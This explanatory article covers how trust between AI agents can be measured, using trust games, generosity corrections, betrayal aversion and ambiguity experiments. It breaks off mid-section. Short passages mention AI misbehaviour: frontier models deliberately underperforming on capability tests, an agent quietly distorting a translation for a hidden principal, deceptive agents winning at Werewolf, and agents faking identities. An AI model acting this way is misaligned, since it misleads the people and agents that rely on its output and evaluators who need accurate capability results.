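# Measuring trust between AI agents when a counterpart's reliability is unknown

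## What do trust and unknown reliability mean between AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model, or a program built on one, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It may book a flight, write and run code, or place an order. Companies increasingly let agents work together, so each agent has to decide how much to rely on what another gives it. Researchers study this kind of trust mainly with the trust game, borrowed from economics, in which one player may pass money to another, who decides how much to return.

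For example, a manufacturer might use a purchasing agent to compare suppliers. One supplier has sent a forty-page contract in Korean, and another company's agent, which the purchasing agent has never dealt with, offers a translation. The purchasing agent can translate the contract itself, check the offered translation against the original before using it, or use the translation without checking it and advise the manufacturer to sign.

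The purchasing agent is the *trustor*, which decides whether to rely on another agent. The translating agent is the *trustee*, or the *counterpart* when the trustor knows little about it. *Trust* means making oneself vulnerable to a possible loss from another's conduct, and the trustor shows it through its choices, whatever it states. A purchasing agent that calls the translator competent but then checks every clause has not trusted it. *Trustworthiness* is the trustee's tendency to do what the trustor relied on it to do. *Reliability* is the probability that the counterpart delivers, whether its failures come from lack of skill or lack of will.

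This definition of trust comes from economics. In *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, Fehr (2009) defines trust as voluntarily placing resources at another party's disposal, without any legal commitment from that party, in the expectation of gaining by it. The trustor ends up better off than if they hadn't trusted when the trustee is trustworthy, and worse off when the trustee isn't. The purchasing agent fits this definition, although the manufacturer would bear the loss. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for any case where one agent relies on another's output. Its examples include ChatDev and MetaGPT, systems in which agents write software together and each agent's output becomes the next one's input with little validation of its meaning. If the downstream agent has no alternative to relying on that output, it seems more accurate to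 attribute the trust to the system's designers.

How reliable a counterpart needs to be depends on the costs. Suppose translating the contract costs the purchasing agent 6 dollars, checking the translator's version costs 4, and an undetected error costs 30. If a check finds an error, the agent has to translate the contract itself. If *p* is the translator's reliability, relying on it unchecked costs 30(1 − *p*) on average, checking costs 4 + 6(1 − *p*) on average, and doing the work alone always costs 6. Relying is cheapest when *p* is above about 83%, checking is cheapest between about 67% and 83%, and doing the work alone is cheapest below that.

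*Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with the counterpart's actual reliability, as these thresholds require. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand over tasks, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe it as a match between the trust placed in a delegate and the delegate's true capabilities. They add that the delegator must also judge its own capabilities, since it might do the task better itself. Too little trust and too much both cause avoidable losses. With a translator that is right 90% of the time, an agent that always checks loses 4.6 on average when it could lose only 3. With one that is right half the time, an agent that never checks loses 15 on average when it could lose only 6. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that designers should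 aim for people to rely on agents appropriately, not for maximum acceptance.

The need for trust also depends on the cost of checking. If checking were free, the purchasing agent would always check and would hardly need to trust anyone. If a check costs more than 4.8 units, it is not the cheapest option at any level of reliability. Tomašev and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, from open-ended research, where the delegator needs either a delegate it trusts a good deal or expensive oversight.

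### Belief, attitude and act

In everyday use, "trust" refers to several different things. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study, gave a language model a definition that included a belief about someone's reliability or competence, a decision that weighs risks and benefits, and an act of reliance such as delegating a task or sharing a secret. In the contract case, the belief is the purchasing agent's estimate of the chance that the translation is right. The agent's attitude to uncertainty determines what it does with that estimate. Two agents may both put the chance at 85%, but one may still pay for a check because it puts more weight on avoiding large losses. The act is using the translation.

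Fehr gives an example in which the player who is more optimistic about a stranger is less willing to risk money on them. Each player can keep $10 or send it to the stranger, who will return either $15 or $8. Player A thinks the stranger will return $15 with probability 0.3, and player B puts it at 0.4. A sends the money and B keeps it. B is the more trusting player if trust is a belief about the stranger, but A is if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable. Sending is worth $10.10 on average by A's estimate and $10.80 by B's, so both expect to gain by sending, and B's refusal must come from something other than this belief. B may dislike risk, or may have betrayal aversion, an extra reluctance to take a chance when a person rather than luck would cause the loss. Fehr reviews evidence that beliefs, attitudes to risk and betrayal aversion all affect what people do in such games.

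A game records only whether the player sent the money. That choice doesn't reveal how trustworthy the player thought the trustee was, because an optimistic but cautious player may make the same choice as a pessimistic player who is more willing to take risks. Fehr advises researchers who want to measure beliefs to ask players directly how trustworthy they think the trustees are. This works tolerably well with people, but a language model's answer is another output and may not match whatever produced its choice. Mirsky and colleagues point to findings that the reasoning a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer.

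*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by what an agent does. In its survival game, an agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's work. Trusting a wrong answer can be fatal, so an agent that skips the check risks its survival on the teammate being right. Chen makes no claim about the agent's internal beliefs, and the measure doesn't depend on whether a program can feel let down. This avoids a dispute among philosophers, who treat trust between persons as the standard case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most would accept talk of trust in robots only so far as it shares important features with trust between persons.

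### Skill and will

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue against the behavioural approach in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They agree with the economist Oliver Williamson that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only an estimate of probability, but they deny that this is all it means. For example, a father worried about the young man accompanying his daughter asks his son what he knows of the man's character and upbringing, rather than the probability of an assault, because an estimate has to rest on that knowledge. In particular, they argue that doubts about a trustee's competence lead to different decisions and precautions than doubts about its willingness.

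The translator may misread Korean legal terms, which is a failure of skill, or it may understand them and soften the penalty clause because it works for the supplier. We can call the second a failure of will without taking a view on whether machines have minds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, makes this distinction between *capability*, whether an agent can perform an action, and *propensity*, whether it will do so under the conditions of its deployment.

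The calculations above depend only on *p*, so for a single contract it makes no difference whether errors come from poor skill or ill will. The cause does affect what the trustor does next. If the translator lacks skill, the purchasing agent could check the hardest clauses or send it easier documents. If the translator has ill will, the agent should check the payment clauses without warning. A reliability of 90% that depends on the translator's goodwill can also drop suddenly when cheating becomes more profitable.

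Outcomes alone often don't show whether an agent failed because it was unable or unwilling to do the task. Suppose two translators each get nine contracts in ten right, but one makes mistakes when the wording is difficult and the other distorts the tenth contract on purpose. A trustor that only counts right and wrong translations would score them the same. To tell them apart, it would have to know whom the errors favoured, or whether they clustered where nobody was likely to look, and it would need a fair number of errors to see a pattern. An unwilling agent can also pass for an unskilled one, as in experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on capability tests. Testing in advance is of limited help because, as Reid and colleagues point out, one example proves that an agent has a capability, but proving that it lacks one would take exhaustive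 testing against an agent with a reason to hide it.

Reid and colleagues go further, arguing that agents among strangers lose the ability to tell failed coordination from hostility. Their evidence includes WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. This is fair evidence that agents are poor at finding a liar, but weaker evidence about how they judge honest mistakes, because every Werewolf player knows from the start that somebody is lying.

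### Known odds and unknown odds

Now suppose the translator has a published success rate of 90%, measured on contracts of the same kind by an organization the purchasing agent has good reason to believe. The agent still does not know whether this translation is right, but it knows the odds. Economists call this *risk*, uncertainty with known probabilities. If the agent instead considers a second translator that offers the same service but has no record, it faces *ambiguity*, uncertainty with unknown probabilities.

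A crude way to deal with ambiguity is to assume a probability. According to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which treats dependence on another agent as a gamble, simple technical systems often must start from a 50–50 guess about trustworthiness and revise it later. With the costs above, that guess would lead the purchasing agent to do its own translating. The guess also gives a stranger the same probability as a fair coin, even though ten good translations should change the estimate for the stranger a lot, while any number of heads should leave the coin's at 50%.

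An agent may treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently even when its best guess is the same for both. Suppose the purchasing agent has dealt with many translators and, from that experience, also puts the newcomer's reliability at 90%. The expected cost of relying on either translator for a single contract is then 3. If the agent relies on the translator with the published rate but insists on checking the newcomer, it is showing *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown odds that it believes are equally good.

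AI agents' counterparts are usually of the second kind. Developers replace and update models, and a track record applies only to the version that produced it. Chen attributes every result to a dated model release rather than to the company or product line. Conditions also change. Reid and colleagues imagine a reservation-booking agent that passes its evaluation among a handful of competitors, then six months later faces dozens of them using new tactics to compete for scarce slots.

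Frequent change is a problem because reliability takes a while to establish even when nothing changes. If errors are independent, a translator that gets 90% of contracts right will still translate 29 in a row without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A trustor that wants to rule out a reliability of 90% or less at the usual 5% level therefore needs 29 correct results in a row. If the translator is updated halfway through, the earlier results may no longer be useful as evidence.

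An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which supplies instructions, memory and tools. The purchasing agent also can't see any of these when the translator belongs to another company. Knowing which model the translator runs on would not be enough to predict its behaviour, because models can react to small changes in the wording of a prompt. The purchasing agent may not know whose interests the translator serves, either. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to act increasingly on behalf of different people, organisations and other agents, with "associated unknown objectives".

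A record on one task may not carry over to another, either. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of language-model agents as "jagged" compared with people's, high in some domains and lower in others. Agents do best in software engineering, where programs can test the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle more in fields such as law, where checking requires a qualified practitioner. The purchasing agent may learn little from a translator's excellent record on product manuals about how well it will translate contracts.

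Finally, somebody may have faked the record. An agent that registers under many names can supply its own good references. Reid and colleagues see some evidence of invented identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. One owner can run many agents openly, so the ratio does not prove fraud, but it shows that a large number of endorsements may be weak evidence of reliability.

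An agent may delegate to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, or to one it has already come to trust. Most real cases lie between pure risk and pure ambiguity. Even a published reliability of 90% may not hold for the current version of the agent or the current contract.

### Who wants such measurements

Public bodies and funders have begun to ask for better evidence, mostly to prepare for future developments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, dated 11 June 2026, acknowledges that most current cases involve teams of agents under a single actor. It offers grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks that arise when agents deployed by many actors interact. Its priorities include realistic test environments and stress tests of the identity, reputation and commitment protocols that secure dealings between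 agents.

ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, has a more commercial motive. Its *Scaling Trust*, an early formulation of a research programme, aims to have agents find partners, negotiate and verify agreements cheaply on people's behalf. ARIA plans an "Arena" of adversarial challenges with prizes, and would count the programme a success if agents coordinated at least as well as humans on some tasks that involve untrusted settings, private information and competing objectives. That would measure how well agents complete tasks among strangers, but would only indirectly measure their willingness to rely on one another.

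Chen comes closer to asking for a measure of trust itself, and notes that no standard one exists between AI agents. Chen argues that developers can measure an agent's disposition to trust before deployment, and that the governance of agent teams should aim for calibrated trust rather than maximal suspicion. Reid and colleagues give seemingly opposite advice: in open environments, an agent should assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the different counterparts they have in mind. Chen's unreliable teammate is a script that gives right and wrong answers on a fixed schedule, so its record reflects its actual reliability. The strangers that concern Reid and colleagues could behave well only until another agent trusts them with something valuable.

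## How does a trust game turn trust into a number?

The best-known trust game is the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. It pairs a trustor with a stranger for a single exchange of money. The trustor has no record to go on, and must decide how much to put in the stranger's hands anyway. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, describes the procedure:

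1. The experimenter puts the trustors in one room and the trustees in another, pairs them anonymously, and gives everyone ten $1 bills.
2. Each trustor decides how many of the ten bills to send to the trustee, from none to all, and keeps the rest.
3. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends and delivers it to the trustee.
4. The trustee decides how much of the tripled money to return, from nothing to all of it, and the game ends.

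Berg and colleagues designed the experiment so that not even the experimenters could link a decision to a name. They wanted to rule out reasons other than trust for sending money, such as building a reputation over repeated games, relying on a contract or fearing punishment.

If *s* is the amount the trustor sends and *r* the amount the trustee returns, the players end up with:

- Trustor: 10 − *s* + *r*
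- Trustee: 10 + 3*s* − *r*

Suppose the trustor sends $6. The trustee receives $18 and returns $8. The trustor ends with 10 − 6 + 8 = $12 and the trustee with 10 + 18 − 8 = $20. If the trustee had returned nothing, the trustor would have had $4 and the trustee $28.

Each dollar the trustor sends adds two dollars to the pair's total, and returning money doesn't change that total. The trustor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled amount. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of the method, describes the game for any multiplier *K* greater than 1. The break-even share is 1/*K*, so if the experimenter doubled the money instead, the trustee would have to return half.

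Economists work out what selfish players would do by reasoning backwards from the last decision. Returning a dollar costs the trustee a dollar and brings no benefit, because the game is over. A selfish trustee therefore returns nothing, whatever the trustor sent. A trustor who foresees this expects to end with 10 − *s*, which is largest when *s* is zero. Each player ends with $10, although together they could have had $40. Economists call this outcome the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that each player's choice is the best one available at every point in the game, given what will follow.

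The prediction depends on both what the players want and what the trustor believes. A selfish trustor who thinks the trustee may be fair-minded can send money and expect to profit.

### What people do

In the original experiment, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, according to EconPort's online summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. The average across all 32 was $5.16. Five sent all ten dollars, 25 sent between $1 and $8, and two sent nothing.

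The trustees returned $4.66 on average, so the average trustor lost 50 cents, but returns varied widely. Of the 28 trustees whose trustors had sent more than $1, 12 returned nothing or $1, and another 12 returned more than the trustor had sent.

Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 had done. Trustors in this group sent about as much as those in the first, $5.36 on average, but trustees returned $6.46, so the average trustor gained $1.10. The report seems to have raised the amount trustees returned more than the amount trustors sent, though with so few pairs the evidence for either effect is modest.

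Results vary widely across later experiments. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Their earlier version, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 replications in 29 countries. It cites one study in which trustors sent 31% of their money on average and another in which they sent 76%. An AI agent that sent half its money would look trusting compared with the 31% group but wary compared with the 76% group, so a comparison with humans needs to specify which humans and which version of the game.

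### The standard readings

Researchers usually measure trust as the share of the endowment that the trustor sends, and trustworthiness as the share of the available money that the trustee returns. In the original experiment, trustors sent an average of $5.16 of their $10, so trust was about 52%. Trustees returned an average of $4.66 of the $15.48 available, so trustworthiness was about 30%.

There is a good case for treating the share sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. A trustor who sends $6 loses it if the trustee keeps everything, whereas agreeing in a survey that most people can be trusted costs nothing. The game is also simple. Each player makes one decision, and the prediction that selfish players will send and return nothing provides a clear baseline. Because both measures are shares, researchers can compare groups that played for different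 sums in different currencies.

Results from different trust games are less comparable than their common scale suggests. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin attribute about 40% of the variation in trust between replications, and about 30% of the variation in trustworthiness, to differences in how experimenters ran the game. In the larger analysis, the share returned depended on the multiplier, on whether the same people played both roles and on whether they were students. Trustors also sent less when they played with a simulated counterpart, according to *Trust games*. In experiments with AI agents, a trustor may likewise send a different amount depending on whether it believes the trustee is a person or a program.

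The share returned also differs from reliability. If every trustee returned 30% of the tripled money, a trustor who sent $10 would always get back $9. If 45% of trustees returned two thirds and the others kept everything, the average would still be 30%, but the trustor would get back either $20 or nothing. To measure reliability with the game, a researcher has to decide what counts as delivering. If it means returning more than the trustor sent, 12 of the 28 trustees above delivered, or 43%.

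### Taking out generosity

A trustor may send money without expecting any back. Because the trustee receives three dollars for every dollar sent, even a mildly generous person may think a gift is worthwhile, and in the investment game this gift looks the same as trust. A trustee may likewise return money because they would share with anyone who had less, not to repay the trustor.

Cox separated these motives by running three games with different groups of students at the University of Arizona:

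- **The investment game**, with 32 pairs.
- **A game without returns**, with 30 pairs. The trustor could send money as before and the experimenter tripled it, but the trustee had no decision to make. Economists call this a *dictator game*, because one player alone decides what both get.
- **A game without sending**, with 32 pairs. The trustor had no decision to make. Each pair started with the amounts that a pair in the investment game had held after the trustor's choice, and the trustee could then give some money to the other player. The players did not know where these amounts came from.

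Trustors sent $5.97 on average in the investment game and $3.63 when trustees could not return anything. Cox attributes the difference of $2.34, about 39% of the amount sent, to trust. Generosity accounts for the other 61%. Trustees returned $4.94 in the investment game and gave $2.06 when the trustor had made no choice. The difference of $2.88, about 58% of the amount returned, is repayment for the trustor's action, which economists call *reciprocity*.

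Suppose, for example, that a trustor would send $3 in the dictator game, where the other player can return nothing, and $7 in the investment game, where the other player can return money. Her choice in the dictator game shows that, if nothing is coming back, she prefers having $7 while the other player has $19 to having $3 while the other has $31. When she sends $7 in the investment game, she risks ending up with the second outcome, which she likes less than one she could have had for certain, so only the extra $4 makes her vulnerable to the trustee.

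The share of the amount sent that reflects generosity varies a lot between experiments. Cox (2000) reported an earlier data set in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, in which trustors sent an average of $6.00 in the investment game and $5.81 when nothing could come back. The 19-cent difference was not statistically significant, and Cox concluded that the experiment gave no evidence of trust. By contrast, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan in which the averages were $4.33 and about $1.35. By Cox's method, generosity would account for 97% of the amount sent in the first experiment and 31% in the second. Researchers therefore can't correct other trust games by subtracting a standard percentage. They would need to run a dictator game with the same players, or at least with players from the same population.

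Two later studies tried Cox's design on people recruited online. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, used Americans from Prolific, a service that recruits research participants. Both replicated Cox's result for trustors but not his result for trustees. In the 2026 study, trustees did not return significantly less when the money reached them automatically than when a trustor chose to send it. The evidence on trustees was already weaker in Cox's own data, where one of three statistical tests showed no significant difference.

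A trustor who only wants the money back may not care whether the trustee is repaying a favour or sharing with someone poorer, but the difference would matter if circumstances changed. For example, a trustee who returns money only because they have become richer than the trustor may return nothing if the trustor started out richer.

Subtraction also assumes that people are equally generous in both games, which may not be true. One of Cox's referees objected that the games might bring different norms of fairness to mind, and later evidence gives this some support. In *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, Detemple (2024) asked participants how they perceived the two games and found that people understood the same game in quite different ways, depending in part on which game they played first. Cox compared groups of different people, so his method gives only a group average. Scoring an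 individual requires the same person to play both games, so the order of play could affect the score.

The $10 limit can also hide trust. Four of Cox's 30 trustors sent all $10 even though they could get nothing back. Anyone that generous can't send more in the investment game, so subtraction would give them a trust score of zero, however confident they were in the trustee.

### Beliefs and caution

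As in Fehr's example, beliefs and caution also affect the amount sent. If the trustor expects the trustee to return a share *q* of the tripled money, the trustor's average payoff is 10 − *s* + 3*qs*, or 10 + *s*(3*q* − 1). When *q* is above a third, each extra dollar sent raises this average, so a trustor who cares only about average earnings should send everything. When *q* is below a third, the same trustor should send nothing. Such a trustor with a firm view of *q* would have no reason to send $4, yet 25 of the 32 original trustors sent some of their money and kept the rest.

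One explanation is caution. Suppose a trustor with $10 thinks there is an 80% chance that the trustee will return half of the tripled money and a 20% chance that they will return nothing. Sending all $10 leaves the trustor with $15 or $0, an average of $12. Sending $4 leaves the trustor with $12 or $6, an average of $10.80. A cautious trustor may prefer to send $4, giving up $1.20 on average to avoid the risk of ending with nothing.

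Another explanation is that trustors expect the share returned to depend on the amount they send. In the original experiment, trustors who sent $5 of their $10 got back $7.17 on average, a gain of $2.17, while those who sent all $10 got back $10.20, a gain of 20 cents. But only six people sent $5 and five sent $10, and in the group that had read the report, sending all $10 brought the larger gain.

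Generosity or a moral norm could also explain a partial transfer. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that trust often does not pay in these experiments, so if people treated it purely as an investment, they would keep making bad investments.

There is some direct evidence that beliefs matter. In Chaudhuri and Gangadharan's experiment, the amount that players expected to get back predicted how much more they sent in the trust game than in the dictator game. When the same players meet repeatedly, the trustor can also learn from the partner's record. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies, found that the partner's rate of returning money influenced this learning far more than anything else. This is one of the few pooled results on trustors who have such a record.

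It is less clear whether the amount people send depends on their attitude to risk. Houser and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, measured risk attitudes with a standard set of lotteries and found no systematic link with the amounts sent. Fairley and colleagues did find a link when they measured risk attitudes inside a trust game, by telling trustors how many of four possible trustees would return money, but the standard lotteries again failed to predict the amounts sent. People may treat the risk of trusting someone differently from the risk of a lottery, partly because they are averse to betrayal and partly because they don't know the odds that a stranger is honest.

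### The yes-or-no game

A simpler version of the game makes it easier to work out what a trustor has to believe. The trustor either trusts or doesn't, and the trustee either shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, used these payoffs, in points that they later exchanged for money:

| What happens | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
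| The trustor does not trust | 10 | 10 |
| The trustor trusts and the trustee shares | 15 | 15 |
| The trustor trusts and the trustee does not share | 8 | 22 |

The prediction for selfish players is the same as before. The trustee would take 22 rather than share and get 15, so the trustor would take a sure 10 rather than trust and get 8.

If *p* is the probability that the trustee shares, trusting is worth 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) on average. The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which this equals the sure payoff:

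15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10

7*p* = 2

*p* = 2/7, or about 29%

A trustor who cares only about average earnings should trust when *p* is above 2/7. Fehr's two players faced the same payoffs, and both thought *p* was higher than that. In general, the break-even probability is the sure payoff minus the bad one, divided by the good payoff minus the bad one. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also describe an older game by the economist David Kreps, in which the trustor gets 0 for not trusting, 10 if the trustee honours the trust and −5 if not, so the break-even probability is 5/15, or a third.

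In this version, *p* is the trustee's reliability, and we don't have to decide how large a returned share counts as delivering. EconPort describes a yes-or-no game that Cox and Deck ran with different payoffs. In that game, 17 of 30 trustors trusted, and 13 of the 17 got nothing back, so the reliability of the trustees they met was 4/17, or about 24%.

A yes-or-no game is simple, but a trustor who puts *p* at 30% and one who puts it at 90% may make the same choice. Johnson and Mislin left such games out of *Cultures of Kindness* because they don't show degrees of trust.

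Generosity can still affect the choice, too. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) lists concern for the trustee's earnings among the determinants of trust, and its effect is especially large with the payoffs above. Suppose the trustor values each point the trustee gets at a tenth of a point of their own. Not trusting is then worth 10 + 1 = 11, trusting a trustee who shares is worth 15 + 1.5 = 16.5, and trusting one who doesn't is worth 8 + 2.2 = 10.2. The break-even probability falls from 29% to about 13%. If the trustor values the trustee's points at a fifth of their own, not trusting is worth 12 and a betrayal is worth 12.4, so the trustor should trust even if certain that the trustee won't share. In the investment game, a trustor would have to value the trustee's money at more than a third of their own before sending any while expecting nothing back.

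A decision to trust in one game is also weak evidence of how an agent would act when the stakes differ. Here the trustor risks 2 points to gain 5, so trusting is worthwhile if the counterpart delivers at least 29% of the time. The purchasing agent in the contract example needed a reliability of about 83% before using a translation unchecked. An agent could therefore trust in the game but check the translation, even if it believed both counterparts were equally reliable.

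## How is trust under unknown odds told apart from trust under known odds?

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that reveals whether somebody dislikes unknown odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls. Another holds only red and green balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player picks an urn, draws a ball and wins a prize if the ball is red.

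Suppose she picks the known urn. She may dislike unknown odds, or she may think the unknown urn contains few red balls. To find out which, the experimenter offers the same choice with green as the winning colour. If she thinks the unknown urn contains few red balls, she must think it contains many green ones, so she should now pick it. But people tend to pick the known urn whichever colour wins, as Li, Turmunkh and Wakker note in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (2020).

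No single probability fits both choices. Let *r* be the chance that a ball from the unknown urn is red. If the player always takes the bet she thinks is more likely to win, her choice when red wins implies that *r* is below 0.5, but her choice when green wins implies that 1 − *r* is below 0.5, so *r* is above 0.5.

The contradiction disappears if the player thinks *r* is exactly 0.5 but values a bet less when she doesn't know its odds. Her *matching probability* for an event measures how much less. It is the known chance of winning a prize that she values as much as a bet that pays the same prize if the event happens. Suppose she values a bet on red from the unknown urn as much as a known 45% chance of the same prize, and values a bet on green the same way. Her matching probabilities add up to 90%, which is 10 percentage points less than the 100% that her beliefs about the two colours must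 add up to. This gap reflects ambiguity aversion.

### Why a trustee is harder to measure than an urn

A trustee's decision resembles a draw from the unknown urn, because the trustor doesn't know what share of trustees are honest. With the urn, an experimenter can assume that the player thinks red and green are equally likely, because nothing distinguishes them. The experimenter can't assume this about trust, because one trustor may have good reasons to expect a trustee to keep the money, and another may expect the opposite. The urn player can also bet on either color, but the trustor can bet only on the trustee's honesty. A trustor who refuses to trust gets the same fixed sum whether or not the trustee would have cheated.

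Refusing to trust can therefore have several causes. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, illustrate this with a game in which the trustor gets €10 for refusing, while trusting brings €15, €10 or €8, depending on the trustee. Consider three trustors who all think the three outcomes are equally likely:

- One cares only about average earnings. Trusting is worth (15 + 10 + 8)/3 = €11, so she trusts.
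- Another dislikes ending up poorer than the trustee, who gets more than she does in the two worse outcomes. If each euro of difference bothers her as much as losing 15 cents, trusting is worth €9.90 and she refuses.
- The last doesn't mind being poorer but dislikes unknown odds. She puts half the weight on the worst outcome and half on the average, so trusting is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 11 = €9.50, and she refuses too.

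A pessimist who thinks €8 is by far the likeliest outcome would also refuse, without any dislike of unknown odds.

One approach is to measure people's ambiguity aversion with urns and test whether it predicts how they play a trust game. But people may dislike an urn with unknown odds without disliking uncertainty about other people, so their urn choices could be a misleading measure of the second.

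Other experiments give some trustors exact odds and others vaguer information. Li and colleagues mention two. Clots-Figueras, González and Kujal found no significant difference between the two kinds of information, while Evans and Krueger found that exact odds affected trustors more than ambiguous information did. Neither result isolates ambiguity aversion, because information about trustees also changes what trustors believe about them. A trustor who hears that 40% of trustees are honest may trust more because she had expected 20%, even if she is not averse to unknown odds.

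### Asking how good the odds have to be

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tried to remove beliefs from the measurement. They used the yes-or-no game in which a trustor gets 10 points for refusing to trust, 15 for trusting a trustee who shares and 8 for trusting one who doesn't. They asked trustors how high the chance of meeting a trustee who shares would have to be for them to trust. The answer is the trustor's *minimum acceptable probability*. An optimist and a pessimist can give the same answer because it is the chance they would need, not the chance they expect.

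The procedure gave trustors a reason to answer honestly. While trustors stated their minimum, each trustee decided whether to share if trusted. The experimenters then calculated the percentage of trustees in the session who had chosen to share. If it was at least as high as a trustor's minimum, she trusted and her own trustee's decision determined her payoff. Otherwise she got 10 points. Suppose a trustor's true minimum is 40%. If she says 60% and half the trustees share, she misses a gamble she would have accepted. If she says 20% and 29% of them share, she has to take a gamble she would have refused.

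A trustor might state a high minimum because she dislikes gambling, or because she dislikes the trustee ending up with 22 points while she has 8. To separate these motives from a dislike of being let down, Bohnet and Zeckhauser ran two other versions with different people. In a *risky dictator game*, the possible payoffs for both players were the same as in the trust game, but a draw of marbles from a bowl decided the outcome and the other player did nothing. In a solo gamble, marbles also decided the outcome, and there was no other player.

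For these two versions, the experimenters set the chance of the good outcome at 29%, because nine of the 31 trustees in the trust game had chosen to share. They sealed the number in an envelope and taped it to the blackboard before anyone answered. Participants therefore didn't know the odds in any of the three versions when they stated their minimum.

| Version | What decides the outcome | People stating a minimum | Mean | Median |
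|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | The trustee | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Risky dictator game | A marble, with a second player affected | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Solo gamble | A marble, with nobody else affected | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Trustors required an average 54% chance of the good outcome when a person decided, but only 32% in the risky dictator game, where a marble draw decided and both players' payoffs were the same as in the trust game. This difference was statistically significant. The risky dictator game and the solo gamble didn't differ significantly, so the other player's earnings seem to have had little effect on average. They probably mattered to some individuals, since 28% of trustors in the risky dictator game accepted odds below the break-even point of 2/7.

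Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap of 22 percentage points to betrayal aversion. Bohnet and colleagues later expressed the idea as a formula. Let the good outcome be worth 1 to the trustor, the bad outcome 0 and the sure payoff *s*. When a marble decides, the minimum acceptable probability is simply *s*. If betrayal adds a psychological cost *c*, the bad outcome in the trust game is worth −*c*, and the minimum *m* satisfies:

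*m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × (−*c*) = *s*

*m* = (*s* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

If we treat the two averages as one typical person's answers, *s* is 0.32 and *m* is 0.54, which makes *c* about 0.48. Being betrayed would then hurt about 1.5 times as much as getting 8 points instead of 15.

The 2004 experiment was small and took place in one American city. Bohnet and colleagues extended it to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey with 688 more participants. Across all six countries, the gap between the trust game and the risky dictator game averaged 15 points, ranging from 8 in Brazil to 25 in Oman. The gaps in Brazil and China were not statistically significant, and the 11-point gap in Switzerland was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The evidence for a gap in the whole sample is strong, but the size of the gap in any one country is uncertain.

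### What could explain the gap?

A higher minimum shows that trustors find the trust game less attractive, but not why. Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered other possible causes. Trustors may dislike giving up control to another person, having to judge someone's character, putting a stranger in an awkward position, or owing their earnings to someone's kindness.

As evidence for betrayal aversion, Bohnet and Zeckhauser cited experiments in which employers paid to punish workers who had accepted a high wage and then shirked. The employers clearly resented the shirking, but it doesn't follow that people foresee such resentment and demand better odds because of it.

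A more direct test varies whether the trustor can find out about a betrayal. If people avoid trusting because betrayal feels bad, they should trust more when they will never learn of it. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a laboratory study, ran this test with the probability of betrayal held fixed. Trustors invested about a third less when they could learn that their trustee had betrayed them. This is good evidence for betrayal aversion, because loss of control and the awkwardness of testing a stranger should be much the same in both cases.

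### Betting on everything the trustee might do

None of these experiments measured trustors' attitudes toward the unknown odds themselves. In 2018, Baillon and co-authors published a way to do this that works for events without urn-like symmetry, and Li and colleagues applied it to a trust game. The method adds a bet on each thing the trustee might do, including cheating, because the trust game alone doesn't offer these bets.

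Their trustee had three options:

| Trustee's choice | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €10 | €18 |
| Keep | €8 | €22 |

If the trustor refused to trust, both players got €10. The middle option let the trustee take a larger share while leaving the trustor no worse off than if she had refused. Li and colleagues added it because one of the two indices below needs at least three possible events.

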